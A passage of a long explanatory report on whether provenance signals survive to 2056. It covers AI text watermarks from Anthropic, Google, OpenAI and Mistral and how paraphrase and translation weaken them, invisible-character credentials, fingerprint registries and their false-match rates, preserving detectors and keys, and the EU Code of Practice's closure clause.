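The SynthID-Text column is the most important because Google and Anthropic both use versions of that watermark. It could no longer be detected in half the texts after the heavier paraphrase, and in more than three quarters after translation into French and back. The fixed list held up much better because changing one word doesn't affect the score of the next. But anyone with enough marked text can reconstruct the list by counting which words are unusually common, so it is a poor choice for a company worried about forgery.

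Small differences in the table may be noise. For example, the fixed list appears to do better when a tenth of the text is marked than when a quarter is, which makes little sense.

Better paraphrasers damage watermarks more. Tamim and Khan (2026) report in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* that, in the same benchmark, a single rewrite by ChatGPT brought every tested method below 30%. One thorough rewrite may therefore damage a watermark more than the hundreds of small random changes described in the previous section.

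Tamim and Khan's own experiment produced even worse results, but they rest on only 20 texts. They made 30 marked texts with each of three schemes and had a small AI model rewrite them repeatedly, keeping only rewrites that stayed close in meaning. Before any editing, the detectors found the watermark in only 9 of the green-list texts, 5 of the fixed-list texts and 6 of the texts marked with an open version of SynthID-Text. Among rewrites of those 20 texts, 100% lost the watermark with the green list and the fixed list, and 98.3% with SynthID-Text.

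Liang's team detected almost all unedited texts watermarked with the same three schemes. Tamim and Khan used stricter thresholds for two of the schemes, and their set-up probably produced weak watermarks to begin with. Detection rates therefore depend heavily on the settings. The open SynthID-Text detector also flagged 5.4% of paraphrased human writing as watermarked, a serious error rate for anyone using it as evidence.

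Both studies used open implementations of SynthID-Text, so the versions that Google and Anthropic run may do better or worse.

### Translation can remove one mark and add another

Translation replaces nearly every word, so a detector that scores word choices has almost nothing left to find. A scheme called XSIR is designed to solve this by giving words with the same meaning the same preference in every language. *Uncovering the Hidden Threat of Text Watermarking from Users with Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (Al Ghanim, Xue and colleagues, 2025) tested XSIR and three other schemes in English, Arabic, Chinese and Indonesian, with 500 examples. All four were vulnerable to attacks that used translation, though XSIR showed some promise.

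Al Ghanim and colleagues also describe how ordinary users can remove a watermark by accident. Someone might ask a chatbot a question in one language, translate the answer into another and tidy it up, without knowing that the answer was watermarked.

An AI translator may add a new watermark. Anthropic confirms that Claude's translations carry one, because Claude chooses every word. Other companies' tools may add nothing, since the European Commission exempts translations from the marking duty. Suppose Claude invented an eyewitness account in English and another company's tool translated it into Italian, while Claude translated a real survivor's account from Italian into English. In 2056, the real account could carry a strong watermark and the invented one none.

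Paraphrasing text with a second AI system may also erase the first company's watermark, as Puccetti notes, and add the second company's.

Watermarks may also be harder to detect in some languages even without translation. *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking* (2026) found large gaps in detection between languages, mostly between language families. A detection rate measured in English may therefore be badly wrong for an archive in another language.

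### What Claude's watermark can show

Anthropic described its watermark on 14 August 2026. It is a version of SynthID-Text, adds no characters to the text, and contains nothing that identifies the user. Someone with the key can estimate how likely it is that Claude wrote at least part of a text. The test cannot confirm that a person wrote the text, and it cannot detect text from other companies' models, which use different keys and perhaps different methods.

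The watermark is weak wherever Claude has little choice of words. In Anthropic's example, only one word can follow "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", so the watermark cannot affect the choice. Most code is similar, though comments leave some freedom. This is a problem for historians, because a list of water levels, street names and times will contain much less of the signal than an atmospheric description of the same length.

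Proofreading leaves little trace either. If Claude corrects 20 words in a survivor's 800-word account, the green-list formula gives a z-score of about 0.3, far too low to detect the watermark. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* warned that press releases could end up watermarked even if companies used Claude only to clean them up. Extensive clean-up could have that effect, but correcting a few commas is unlikely to.

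If the survivor instead asks Claude to heavily edit a rough draft so that it reads well, Claude chooses nearly every word, just as it would if asked to invent a survivor. Both accounts would be strongly marked, because the watermark records how the words were chosen and contains no information about where the facts came from. Anthropic acknowledges that the watermark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. A historian who treated every marked account as an invention would discard real testimony, especially from people who needed help with writing.

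Since August, Anthropic has extended the watermark to older models, as far back as Claude Opus 3, and to Claude models used through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Anything the older models wrote before the change remains unmarked. For six of these models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes settings such as temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely words.

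### What Google, OpenAI and Mistral do

Google uses SynthID-Text in Gemini, as Sander and colleagues note, and has published code that lets others build their own versions. Outsiders cannot detect Gemini's watermark with this code alone, because detection also requires Google's key.

OpenAI came later to watermarking text, although Aaronson had made his proposal while working there. In August 2026, Axios still described OpenAI's watermarking as focused mainly on images and audio. OpenAI announced the extension to text in the EU that October. ChatGPT text from before then is therefore unlikely to carry a watermark, and text from outside the EU may lack one even later.

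Mistral, a French AI company, introduced its text-marking system on 2 December 2026. Its *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency* explains that marking is always on in Vibe, its assistant, except for transcription and text-recognition models. Marking is off by default for developers using its API or Studio platform, partly because some may want to apply their own marks. The public can check text on a Mistral web page. The detector doesn't separate marked passages from the unmarked text around them, so it may flag a whole document because of one AI-written part.

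People who run open models themselves can avoid all of these schemes. The watermark is in the software that picks the words, outside the model, and a user can simply leave that software out. Researchers are working on ways to build the signal into the model's own parameters. Puccetti finds that this produces a weaker signal, which needs longer texts, and that further training can remove it. (Marked text can also leave traces in models trained on it.)

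### Credentials hidden in invisible characters

Anthropic's watermark does not consist of zero-width characters, though many academics wondered whether it did when it was announced, according to Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text*. Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification, however, provides a way to embed a manifest in plain text, and Puccetti describes similar work on credentials for single sentences.

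The method relies on Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number. Unicode includes 256 variation selectors, which fonts use to choose between forms of a symbol and which normally display nothing. Since a byte also has 256 possible values, each selector can represent one byte. A 2,000-byte credential would become 2,000 invisible characters in the text.

Unlike a statistical watermark, a credential embedded in text as hidden characters is signed, can record who made the text and when, and works on text of any length. It also survives ordinary copy and paste, as long as both programs preserve the hidden characters.

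Many programs don't preserve hidden characters, because they interfere with searching and comparing text. A simple search for "flood" will miss the word if there is a hidden character inside it, and two sentences that look identical may fail to match. Software therefore often normalises text, which means converting it to a standard form before storing or comparing it. NFKC_Casefold, Unicode's form for comparing text while ignoring capitals and similar differences, deletes variation selectors and most other invisible characters. Security filters may remove them too, because attackers can use them to hide instructions. A database that cleans its text this way will remove the credentials from millions of documents at once, without visibly changing the words.

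Printing also removes invisible characters, and text recognition can't restore them because a scanner captures only ink. According to Puccetti, anyone with basic programming skills can delete them on purpose.

Correcting a single spelling invalidates the credential, even if every hidden character survives. An archive that preserves a document's exact characters could still verify its credential, subject to the problems with certificates and algorithms described earlier. If a 300-word passage is printed in a book and later digitized without rewording, the credential is lost, but anyone with the key may still be able to read the statistical watermark.

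## Registries and fingerprints that recover lost provenance

A surviving watermark often holds only a reference number, so somebody has to keep the record it refers to. C2PA calls these records manifests and the place that stores them a manifest repository. A reader can use the repository to recover a picture's credential years after a platform stripped it from the file, if the picture can still be matched to the right entry.

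### How a stripped picture gets its credential back

Suppose that the press photographer's newspaper belongs to a group of news organisations that runs a shared repository, an arrangement that C2PA uses as an example in its guidance. Recovery then works like this:

1. Her editing program adds an invisible watermark containing an identifier, computes a fingerprint of the picture, or does both. It adds the watermark before signing, because a later change to the pixels would break the hard binding.
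2. The program writes a soft-binding assertion into the manifest. This gives the name of the algorithm and the identifier or fingerprint, and the program then signs the manifest as usual.
3. The newspaper sends a copy of the manifest to the repository, which files it under the identifier or fingerprint.
4. A social network compresses the picture again and drops the manifest. In 2056 the historian finds this copy.
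5. Her software reads the identifier from the pixels, or computes the fingerprint again, and sends it to the repository.
6. The repository replies with the reference numbers of any matching manifests, and her software fetches them.
7. She compares her copy with the thumbnail in the manifest.

C2PA has standardised the exchange in steps 5 and 6 as the Soft Binding Resolution API, a set of web requests that any repository can support. Adobe's *CAI Soft binding resolution API* documents a working version. A program decodes a TrustMark identifier and sends it to Adobe's server along with the picture, so the server can also use an Adobe fingerprint. The user needs a key from Adobe. C2PA recommends computing the soft binding on the user's device so the picture never leaves it, but Adobe's method gives up that privacy.

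The comparison in step 7 guards against someone copying a watermark from one picture into another. Software can do part of this comparison if the manifest also contains a fingerprint, because the wrong picture's fingerprint will not match.

A repository can also expose a false manifest. In one of C2PA's scenarios, a citizen journalist films civil unrest and stores the manifest. Several years later, someone replaces the manifest in the video and presents the footage as recent. A news producer looks up the soft binding and finds the original manifest, which has an earlier timestamp.

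C2PA expects many repositories to emerge, perhaps one for each industry, rather than a single central one. It also describes directory services that would point a reader to the right repository. The historian would therefore need both the directory and the repository to be working.

Her software must also use the same algorithm as the photographer's. C2PA keeps a list of algorithm names for this purpose. On 16 September 2026 it had 53 entries, 44 watermarks and 9 fingerprints, according to Kazempourradi and colleagues. Only one of the fingerprints, the International Standard Content Code (ISCC), is an open standard that covers several media. Another entry is an ordinary cryptographic hash, which finds only identical files, and the rest are proprietary services. If an old manifest names one of those services, a reader in 2056 will still need the company's software.

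### How well fingerprints find altered copies

PDQ, an image fingerprint from Meta, is an example of the simpler methods. It shrinks a picture to 64 by 64 grey pixels, describes the result as a mixture of patterns, much as JPEG does, and reduces that description to 256 bits. Two pictures match if only a few bits differ. Newer methods use neural networks to turn each picture into a list of several hundred numbers or more, with similar pictures getting similar lists.

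Kazempourradi's team tested 21 image fingerprints on a registry of 98,985 product photographs. They made copies of 2,000 registered pictures using 35 kinds of change, and altered unregistered pictures in the same ways. They then set each fingerprint's threshold so that only one in ten million comparisons between an unregistered picture and a registered one would produce a match. A copy counted as detected if the best match was the right picture and its score passed the threshold.

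| Fingerprint | Copies detected | Right picture ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| ISC21 winner (neural, trained to find copies) | 75.5% | 92% |
| SSCD (neural, trained to find copies) | 71.2% | 93% |
| DINOv2-B (neural, general purpose) | 65.0% | 87% |
| PDQ | 49.5% | 58% |
| ISCC, 256 bits | 45.8% | 56% |
| ISCC, 64 bits | 42.7% | 56% |

These percentages depend on the mixture of changes tested, so a registry might find a different share of old web pictures. Nearly every method worked well on pictures that had been compressed, resized or changed in brightness, but results for cropped pictures varied widely. When the researchers kept the middle 70% of each side, about half the picture, PDQ never ranked the right picture first, while ISCC did so for 12% and SSCD for 98%. Almost every method failed on pictures placed inside screenshots, and even the best found only 18% of them.

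A registry operator may not be able to use the two best methods, because their developers trained them on data licensed only for non-commercial research. DINOv2-B is the strongest option with a permissive licence. ISCC has an advantage for a historian, because anyone can write new software from the published standard. It also gave identical codes on two different types of computer, which two of the older fingerprints did not. ISCC is the fingerprint that readers are most likely to be able to compute in 2056, but for now it misses more than half of the altered copies.

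The last column of the table shows that DINOv2-B ranked the right picture first for 87% of copies, though about a quarter of those scored too low to pass the threshold. A historian who checks the top candidate herself can recover many of these matches. However, the search also returns a top candidate for a picture that was never registered, and that candidate is always wrong.

### Why a growing registry makes more mistakes

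Every search compares one picture with everything in the registry. If a registry has N items and each comparison produces a false match with probability p, the expected number of false matches per search is

N × p.

If each registered item has a one in ten million chance of falsely matching a search, a registry of 100,000 items gives 0.01 false matches per search on average. The benchmark results were close to this. Of 26,820 searches for unregistered pictures, PDQ wrongly matched 267 (1.0%) and the smaller version of DINOv2 180 (0.7%).

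| Items in the registry | False matches per search, p = 1 in 10 million | False matches per search, p = 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 10 million | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1 billion | 100 | 1 |
| 10 billion | 1,000 | 10 |

With an average of one false match per search, about 63% of searches for an unregistered picture would return at least one false match if the comparisons were independent.

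If a registry starts with 100,000 items in 2026 and grows tenfold every decade, it will hold 100 million by 2056. A search that gave 0.01 false matches in 2026 will then give ten with the same software. The last row of the table is also plausible, since SynthID alone has already marked that many images and video frames.

Even at a low error rate, false matches can outnumber true ones if few of the pictures are registered. Say the historian searches the smallest registry for 10,000 pictures and it contains only 100 of them. A fingerprint that detects 65% of copies finds 65 of the 100, but the other 9,900 pictures produce about 99 false matches, so most of her matches are wrong.

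#### What an operator can do about it

The operator can demand closer matches, but will then miss more true copies. When Kazempourradi and colleagues lowered p to one in 100 million, SSCD's detection rate fell from 71.2% to 69.7%, and the smaller DINOv2's fell from 61.2% to 57.1%. The 64-bit ISCC code stopped working because even an identical code was no longer strong enough evidence.

For a registry of ten million items to keep false matches down to one search in a hundred, p, the chance of a false match in a single comparison, must be about one in a billion. The benchmark could not test a rate that low. The researchers set the thresholds using about 2.7 billion comparisons, which would produce only two or three false matches at that rate, and they required at least five.

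An operator may be unable to switch to a better fingerprint later, which Young and colleagues list among the limitations of fingerprinting. New codes have to be computed from the pictures, so an operator that kept only the old codes cannot replace them. A registry meant to last decades should therefore keep the pictures too, or at least good-quality copies.

Restricting the search by date would also help. If the historian knows that her copy comes from a network that closed in 2031, she can ignore everything registered after that year, which in effect shrinks the registry to its size then. Version 2.2 of C2PA's interface has no date field, so she would have to filter the results afterwards, and by default a repository returns at most ten.

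#### Near-copies

The formula uses an average, but false matches cluster around similar pictures. The product catalogue in the benchmark contained the same artwork on cases for different phones and the same ring with different stones. The researchers removed most of these near-copies before testing. When they kept the near-copies and counted each as a separate item, no fingerprint detected more than 24% of copies, because the thresholds had to be strict enough to tell near-copies apart. A second check that compared fine details did not improve detection, because near-copies shared those details too.

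Even the worst method confused different photographs of the same product in only 0.7% of cases, so pictures by two photographers in the same flooded square should rarely be confused. The greater risk is confusing versions of a single picture, such as an agency's crop, a recoloured magazine copy and an AI edit, each with its own manifest. An archive that renews a credential by adding a new manifest creates another version, so near-copies will probably accumulate faster than new pictures.

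Kazempourradi's team recommends grouping such versions under one entry and treating a match as a pointer to several possible manifests. This suits historians, who would usually want to see every version.

#### Why watermark identifiers scale better

Watermarks with long identifiers avoid most of this problem. TrustMark's payload in the benchmark was 61 bits, enough for about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ different identifiers. As the section on image watermarks explained, its detector sometimes reads an identifier in a picture that never had one. If that identifier is effectively random, the chance that it belongs to any of ten million registered pictures is about one in 230 billion. Checking identifiers against the registry therefore removes nearly all false alarms.

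Short identifiers can repeat across recordings. AudioSeal's 16 bits allow only 65,536 identifiers, and when the researchers assigned them at random to 200 recordings, two recordings got the same one.

### Using a watermark and a fingerprint together

When Kazempourradi and colleagues tested a watermark and a fingerprint on the same pictures, the two often failed on the same copies, so a registry that used both would recover only modestly more than with either alone. They put the TrustMark watermark in the registered pictures and repeated the 35 changes. TrustMark gave the right identifier for 62% of the copies, the smaller DINOv2 identified 61%, and at least one of them succeeded on 69%. If their failures had been unrelated, the total would have been about 85%.

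Each method still covers some of the other's weaknesses. TrustMark handled added noise and text overlays better, whereas the fingerprint handled added borders and five-degree rotations better. Both failed on tight crops, rotations of 15 degrees or more, and pictures placed inside a screenshot or another photograph. Replacing DINOv2 with the ISC21 winner raised the total to 78%.

The balance between watermarks and fingerprints was different for audio and video. AudioSeal's exact identifier survived in only 24% of audio copies, while Chromaprint, an open-source audio fingerprint, identified 67%. Together they covered 71%. For video, the Video Seal watermark passed in 92% of cases, and fingerprints added almost nothing. The researchers checked Video Seal against a payload they already knew, so the 92% doesn't show that someone could have used the watermark to find the right registry entry.

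Watermarks can also interfere with fingerprints. Adding a TrustMark watermark changed the ISCC codes of 62.0% of the images so much that they no longer matched the unmarked originals. PDQ lost only 0.3% of its matches in the same test. ISCC trims plain borders before computing its code, and the researchers think the faint watermark changed how much of the white background it removed. Ordinary photographs may be less affected.

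The remedy is to compute the fingerprint from the watermarked version that the public will see. When the registry held ISCC codes from the unmarked pictures instead, detection of altered copies fell from 47% to 19%. An operator that fingerprints the unmarked pictures in 2026 and doesn't keep the published files cannot correct the mistake later.

### How much confidence a recovered manifest deserves

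Young and colleagues treat a manifest recovered through a watermark as high-confidence evidence if its hash matches the file. The watermark only helps to find the manifest, while the signature and hash provide the proof. Of the 20 high-confidence combinations in their study, 16 have a matching manifest in the file itself, and the other four depend on a watermark. In two of those four, the file contains a manifest that doesn't match, as it would if someone had replaced the original.

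Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice*, a summary of the study, presents this link between watermarks and manifests as a way to verify more content with high confidence. The link will do little to verify old copies from social networks, because re-encoding has already changed them so that they no longer match the hash.

A match found only through a fingerprint gets the lowest grade. Young and colleagues warn that an attacker can give two different pictures the same fingerprint, and that a small edit can change a picture's meaning without changing its fingerprint. The benchmark supports both concerns. SSCD still recognised 99% of pictures after an edit that covered 1% of the area, which may be enough to remove a distant person or alter a street sign. When the researchers changed unrelated pictures by at most 4 of 255 brightness steps, the ISC21 winner ranked 87% of them as the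 best match for a chosen registered picture. PDQ was much harder to fool, with the attack succeeding for 6% of pictures even with changes of 16 steps.

The grade Young and colleagues give seems too low in one situation. Suppose the watermark detector no longer runs in 2056, and a fingerprint leads the historian to a manifest whose hash matches her file exactly. They still give this result the lowest confidence and want a person to review it. But an exact match between secure hashes shows that the files are the same, however she found the manifest. If the signature is also sound, she would be justified in trusting the result as much as one found through a watermark.

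They also regard fingerprinting as expensive at scale, though the codes themselves are cheap. Kazempourradi and colleagues estimate $1.29 in computing costs to fingerprint a million images with PDQ, and a billion PDQ codes would take up 32 gigabytes. Human review costs more because reviewers need to see the pictures. Storing a 30-kilobyte thumbnail for each of a billion pictures would take 30 terabytes, and the reviewers' pay is an additional cost.

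Young and colleagues leave the design of manifest stores largely open. They call for research into whether organisations should pool their manifests in a central or decentralised collection, who should have access, and how a platform could check the provenance it finds against the provenance it expects. They do not ask how long a store should keep a manifest, though that question may matter most to historians.

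### Logs of generated text

AI companies could also log what their models write so that people can search the logs for a suspicious passage. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Strengthening Information Integrity with Provenance for AI-Generated Text Using ‘Fuzzy Provenance’ Solutions* proposes making such logs public. Companies would publish the output of their free models, with one dated web page per conversation, and search engines would show when a passage exactly matched text on one of those pages.

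A log of conversations would work where text watermarks are weakest. For example, a search of the log could find a whole list of water levels and street names. The date of each conversation would help too, because a newspaper article published before the conversation can't have been copied from it.

Exact matching would miss a translation or thorough paraphrase, and the memo leaves out paid models. A log can also mislead. If a survivor asked a chatbot to correct the spelling in her account, the log would contain nearly all of her own words as the model's output. A historian who found the match might conclude that a machine had invented her story.

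The risk to privacy is high. People ask chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts, and the answers often reveal the questions. The memo proposes publishing only the answers, without personal details and in random order, but says readers might still work out who a user was. It also proposes letting users ask for removal, and discusses publishing answers only with their consent. Each of these protections makes the log less complete, so a failed search would be even weaker evidence than it already is.

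### Public logs of hashes

A public log of hashes reveals much less because it contains no pictures or text, although someone who can guess a short text exactly can check whether its hash is in the log. The owner of a file sends its hash to the log, which records it with a trusted time-stamp. Decades later, anyone with the same file can compute the hash again and find the entry. Operators can keep costs down by covering many hashes with one time-stamp, as evidence records do.

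An entry proves that those exact bytes existed by that date, though they may be much older. The hash doesn't show who made the file, whether a camera or a machine produced it, or whether its caption is true. The historian's recompressed copy would not match an entry for the photographer's original.

Such a log could still protect a manifest repository. C2PA notes that trust in a lookup depends on the repository's integrity, and suggests using a distributed ledger or blockchain, a shared record that no single party can quietly rewrite. If the repository logged a hash of every manifest on arrival, outsiders could later detect an altered or backdated manifest, though they could not restore one that the operator had deleted.

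### What a registry adds and what it needs

A registry's great advantage is that its records remain when platforms strip credentials from files. The photographer's credential would still be in the repository after ten platforms had removed it from the image. A registry can also cover material that never carried a mark, such as an archive's scans of old prints, without changing the files.

A reader who uses a registry depends on an organisation she may never have heard of. Someone has to run the servers, maintain the index and keep the old algorithms working, whereas an embedded manifest needs no server to store it. C2PA also recommends letting creators redact or remove their manifests from a repository, which is sensible for privacy but means a record found in 2030 may be missing in 2056.

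Stripping destroys provenance one copy at a time, and an untouched original may survive on somebody's drive, but a registry failure can affect every stripped copy at once. If the only repository with the photographer's manifest shuts down without handing over its records, no stripped copy of her picture can be traced through it, even if the copy's watermark is readable.

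## Who keeps the keys and detectors when companies and products end

Only a matching detector can read a watermark, so without one a historian can learn nothing from it, even if it survives in every copy of a picture. By 2056, the company that made the detector may have closed or may have stopped supporting it long before. Other provenance signals also depend on things outside the file.

| Signal | What a reader in 2056 needs | Who has it in 2026 |
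|---|---|---|
| Plain metadata | A description of the file format | Anyone |
| Signed credentials | Old trust lists, the top issuers' certificates, revocation records, software that reads the format | C2PA and the certificate issuers |
| Watermarks in images, audio and video | The detector's weights, the software around them, the threshold for a match | Google for SynthID; anyone for open methods such as PixelSeal |
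| Watermarks in text | The secret key, the tokenizer, the scheme's settings, the detector program | The AI company, or a customer that runs the model itself |
| Fingerprints | The algorithm, the stored codes and preferably the pictures | The registry's operator |
| Credentials stripped from a file | The manifest store and its index | The store's operator, such as Adobe |

A detector is useful only if all its parts survive together. The weights, which are the numbers set during a neural network's training, are useless without software that prepares the pixels exactly as the network requires. Even small differences between processors can change a few bits. The network produces a score, so someone must also have recorded what score counts as a match and how often unmarked pictures reach it.

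Keys change over time as well. A careful company replaces its text-watermark key now and then, in case someone has stolen it or worked it out. A historian who doesn't know when a text was written has to try every key. If each test raises false alarms at a rate f and there are V keys, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − f)^V.

With a 1% false-positive rate per key and 30 yearly keys, the chance of at least one false match is 26%. To bring it back to 1%, she would need a z-score of about 3.4 on any single key instead of 2.3. In the green-list example from the section on text, where z = 0.4 × √T, the passage would need about 72 words instead of 34. If she knows the text appeared in September 2026, she can skip all later keys, so whoever keeps the keys should also keep the dates on which each was in use.

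Some keys are already scattered among customers. Mistral asks those who run its models on their own machines to choose their own watermark secrets, sign files with their own certificate, and preserve the keys and root certificate so that they can recognise past marks. This is good security because Mistral can't leak keys it doesn't have. But if one of those customers goes bankrupt in 2034, its administrators are unlikely to think of the watermark keys, and the watermarks in its old output will probably become unreadable.

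### Published detectors and secret ones

A company could avoid most of these problems by publishing its detector, as Meta has done with AudioSeal, so that anyone can keep a copy. But a forger with a copy of an image detector can alter a marked picture slightly, test it, and repeat until the watermark disappears, or adjust a genuine photograph until the detector finds a watermark. Text is even easier to forge, because the common schemes use the same key to influence the choice of words and to detect the watermark, so anyone who can test for the watermark can also write text that carries it.

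Keeping a detector secret makes forgery harder, but the detector's survival then depends on its owner. Suppose each holder has a 3% chance per year of losing the detector through closure, neglect or a change of plans. The chance that one holder still has it after 30 years is 0.97³⁰, or about 40%. If ten holders each have a copy and lose them independently, the chance that at least one copy survives is over 99%. The 3% is only an illustration, but having many copies helps at any plausible rate of loss.

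Most companies have settled on something in between, an online service that accepts a file and returns an answer. The forger can still experiment, but each attempt requires a query, and the company can limit queries or block him. But an online service is no more durable than a secret detector, because users never receive anything they could preserve.

A partial solution is for a company to keep its key secret while the watermark is in use and publish it twenty years later. Anyone could then forge the old watermark, so detecting it would be reliable evidence only for copies that provably existed before the key was published. An archive that had time-stamped its collection before then could use the key to check its files, but the result would be unreliable for an undated copy from a family computer.

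### Systems that companies have already dropped

Camera makers tried to authenticate photographs long before C2PA. In the 2000s Canon sold verification kits, which included a special card reader, for its professional cameras. The camera used a secret key to compute a hash of each picture, and the kit checked the hash. In 2010 Dmitry Sklyarov of ElcomSoft, a Russian security firm, showed how to extract the keys from the cameras. ElcomSoft then published doctored pictures that passed Canon's check, including one of an astronaut with a Soviet flag on the Moon.

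Nikon's system of that period used digital signatures, which are stronger in principle because the verifier doesn't need the private key. But the camera had to store that key to sign photos, and in 2011 ElcomSoft extracted it from a Nikon camera. Both companies eventually dropped their systems.

The owners of authentic photos lost the most. A Canon file from 2008 may still carry a correct authentication code, but a reader now can't tell it from a forgery made after 2010. A working verification kit would help only if an independent record showed that the file existed before the keys became public. Both companies had also stored the secret in every camera they sold, where a determined customer could extract it. Mistral's arrangement for self-hosted models at least gives each customer a different secret.

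OpenAI has retired two detection tools while remaining in business. In January 2023 it released a classifier that guessed from style whether a text was machine-written. By OpenAI's own figures, it recognised 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. OpenAI withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy. That was the right decision, but anyone who had relied on a result, such as a teacher who had accused a student, could no longer repeat the test.

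The other case concerns images. In *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (May 2024), OpenAI offered researchers a tool to recognise images from its DALL-E 3 generator. The tool didn't need a watermark, which was useful because OpenAI's images then had only credentials. The post now has a notice that it describes the 2024 approach, with a link to a newer public tool that, according to OpenAI, looks for supported signals such as C2PA metadata and SynthID. A DALL-E 3 image from 2024 that has lost its credential has no C2PA metadata or SynthID watermark to find.

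Products and research tools usually end long before the companies that make them, and none of these systems ended because a company went out of business. A plan that covers only bankruptcy would therefore miss most of the losses.

### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

The EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), published in June, has the most detailed rules on detectors. Signing it is voluntary and is not conclusive proof that a company complies with the AI Act's marking duty. National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products follow EU rules, monitor signatories' commitments.

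Signatories will apply two layers of marking to images, audio, video and text inside a file such as a PDF. These are signed metadata stating that the content is AI-generated or manipulated, with a time-stamp if the time is available to the system, and an imperceptible watermark. Loose text, such as a chatbot's answer, needs only the watermark, or no marking if it is shorter than 200 tokens. This threshold is expected to fall as methods improve. One layer is also enough for some closed products that prevent their output from leaving the device.

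Under the Code, fingerprints and logs are optional and can't replace marking. The Code also requires companies that log output to keep the logs for a limited time and delete them once they have served their purpose. This protects users, but a log kept under these rules is unlikely to exist in 2056.

The marks and detectors together must withstand a long list of ordinary changes:

- **Changes in place:** adding or removing noise, filtering, recompression, screenshots, voice enhancement, swapping words, lookalike characters and new file formats.
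- **Changes that move things around:** mirroring, cropping, resizing, rotation, altered proportions, shifts in pitch or speed, inserted or deleted characters, paraphrasing, and translation into another language and back.
- **Leaving the computer:** printing and scanning, playing a recording aloud and recording it again, and filming a screen.

Signatories must also assess deliberate attacks, including attempts to copy a mark onto other content or to regenerate a picture without one.

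This list covers much of what happens to files over thirty years, but it sets no pass mark. The commitment applies only as far as is technically feasible, and companies may test against their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist. The list also doesn't include many changes in a row, so a watermark could survive each change singly and still fail after three of them.

Text watermarks are far from withstanding the changes listed. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports the company's figures for textGrain, its new text watermark. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token passages. Detection in mathematics was substantially lower. Swapping a quarter of the words, an ordinary change by the Code's standards, reduced detection to 17%.

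#### Finding the right detector

A reader who finds an unlabelled picture doesn't know whose detector to try. By 2 February 2027, signatories must have adopted at least one way to deal with this. The Code offers three, and also accepts anything comparable:

- A standard interface that sends a query to the relevant companies' detectors and makes the results readable in one place.
- A "signpost", which is a second, publicly readable mark in the content that indicates which detector to use.
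- A detector shared by a group of companies and open to others that want to join.

Of these, the signpost seems best for the long term, because it travels with the content and anyone can read it. In 2056 the historian could learn from it that a picture once had a SynthID watermark, even if nobody can read the watermark. But the signpost would have to survive the same copying, and a forger can imitate a mark whose design is public. The shared detector can keep running if one member closes. A query interface is the weakest choice, since it stops working once the company running it has gone.

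The form of the detector matters just as much. The Code lets signatories choose between a public specification, a program that people run themselves, and a cloud service. An archive can store a specification or a program, but it can't store access to a cloud service. Companies that worry about forgery have good reason to choose the cloud.

### The closure clause

Under Sub-measure 2.1.4 of the Code, a signatory may retire a detection solution if it provides a replacement that works at least as well and can read previously marked content. If it stops providing its solution without a replacement, "for any reason (e.g., business closure)", it will make that solution available to the market surveillance authorities, which can then use it where necessary to detect the company's old output.

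If companies follow the clause, somebody will still have a detector for old marks after a company stops offering its own. The clause covers failed companies and also abandoned products, which pose most of the risk. It would not have saved Canon's scheme, which became worthless because outsiders had extracted the keys, and it has several other gaps.

The Code's promise about old marks binds only companies that signed the Code. The AI Act itself requires output to be detectable but does not include that promise. A company that never signed can satisfy the authorities in some other way, and may have no plan for its old marks.

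The handover duty covers only a detector that the signatory developed itself. Many companies will use another company's detector, as OpenAI does with SynthID in images. If a small watermarking firm closes, the AI companies that used its product may have no detector to hand over. The firm is bound by the duty only if it also signed the Code, which the Code allows but doesn't require.

There is no retention period for the company that replaces a detector or the authority that receives one, and there is no list of what to hand over. A "solution" would presumably include the keys, weights and thresholds it needs to work, but old key versions and the dates they were used would be easy to leave out.

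The authorities may not be able to run what they receive. A large cloud detector can depend on particular chips, internal libraries and engineers who understand it. The clause gives the authorities no budget or duty to maintain the software, and an agency that inspects toys and machinery would have to learn unfamiliar work. The clause also doesn't provide for public access, and the confidentiality safeguards could well prevent a historian from using the detector even if it still works.

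Timing may be the most serious weakness. A failing company has to hand over its detector just when its engineers are leaving and its servers are about to be shut down. An insolvency administrator, whose job is to pay creditors, might prefer to sell the technology. A company that had deposited a working copy every year would have much less to do at the end.

### What the public can check in December 2026

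In October 2026, Google announced that it was opening its SynthID Detector to everyone (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). It had previously limited the site to selected testers for more than a year (Simons, 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*). The detector reads marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao, and Apple is due to join them.

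| Company | Images, video and audio | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Public page, with sign-in and daily limits | Not on the public page |
| OpenAI | Public page and an API for images and audio | Approved researchers and expert organisations |
| Mistral | Public page and API check supported files for signed metadata | Public page and API |
| Anthropic | Signed metadata in supported files | Help with detection promised |

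*Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* (Stan, 2026) noted that Anthropic had released no detector by mid-August. Anthropic has signed the Code and says it will help users and others detect Claude's marks, with details to follow. OpenAI is deciding case by case who can use its text detector, and is keeping it off the public web because of missed watermarks and false alarms. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. The Code permits such restrictions for loose text, but only until more reliable detectors become the state of the art.

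Rijo reports that OpenAI also plans to release textGrain as open source. That would help people preserve the method, but, as with Google's SynthID-Text code, it probably won't help them read OpenAI's own marks without the key.

#### How much depends on Google

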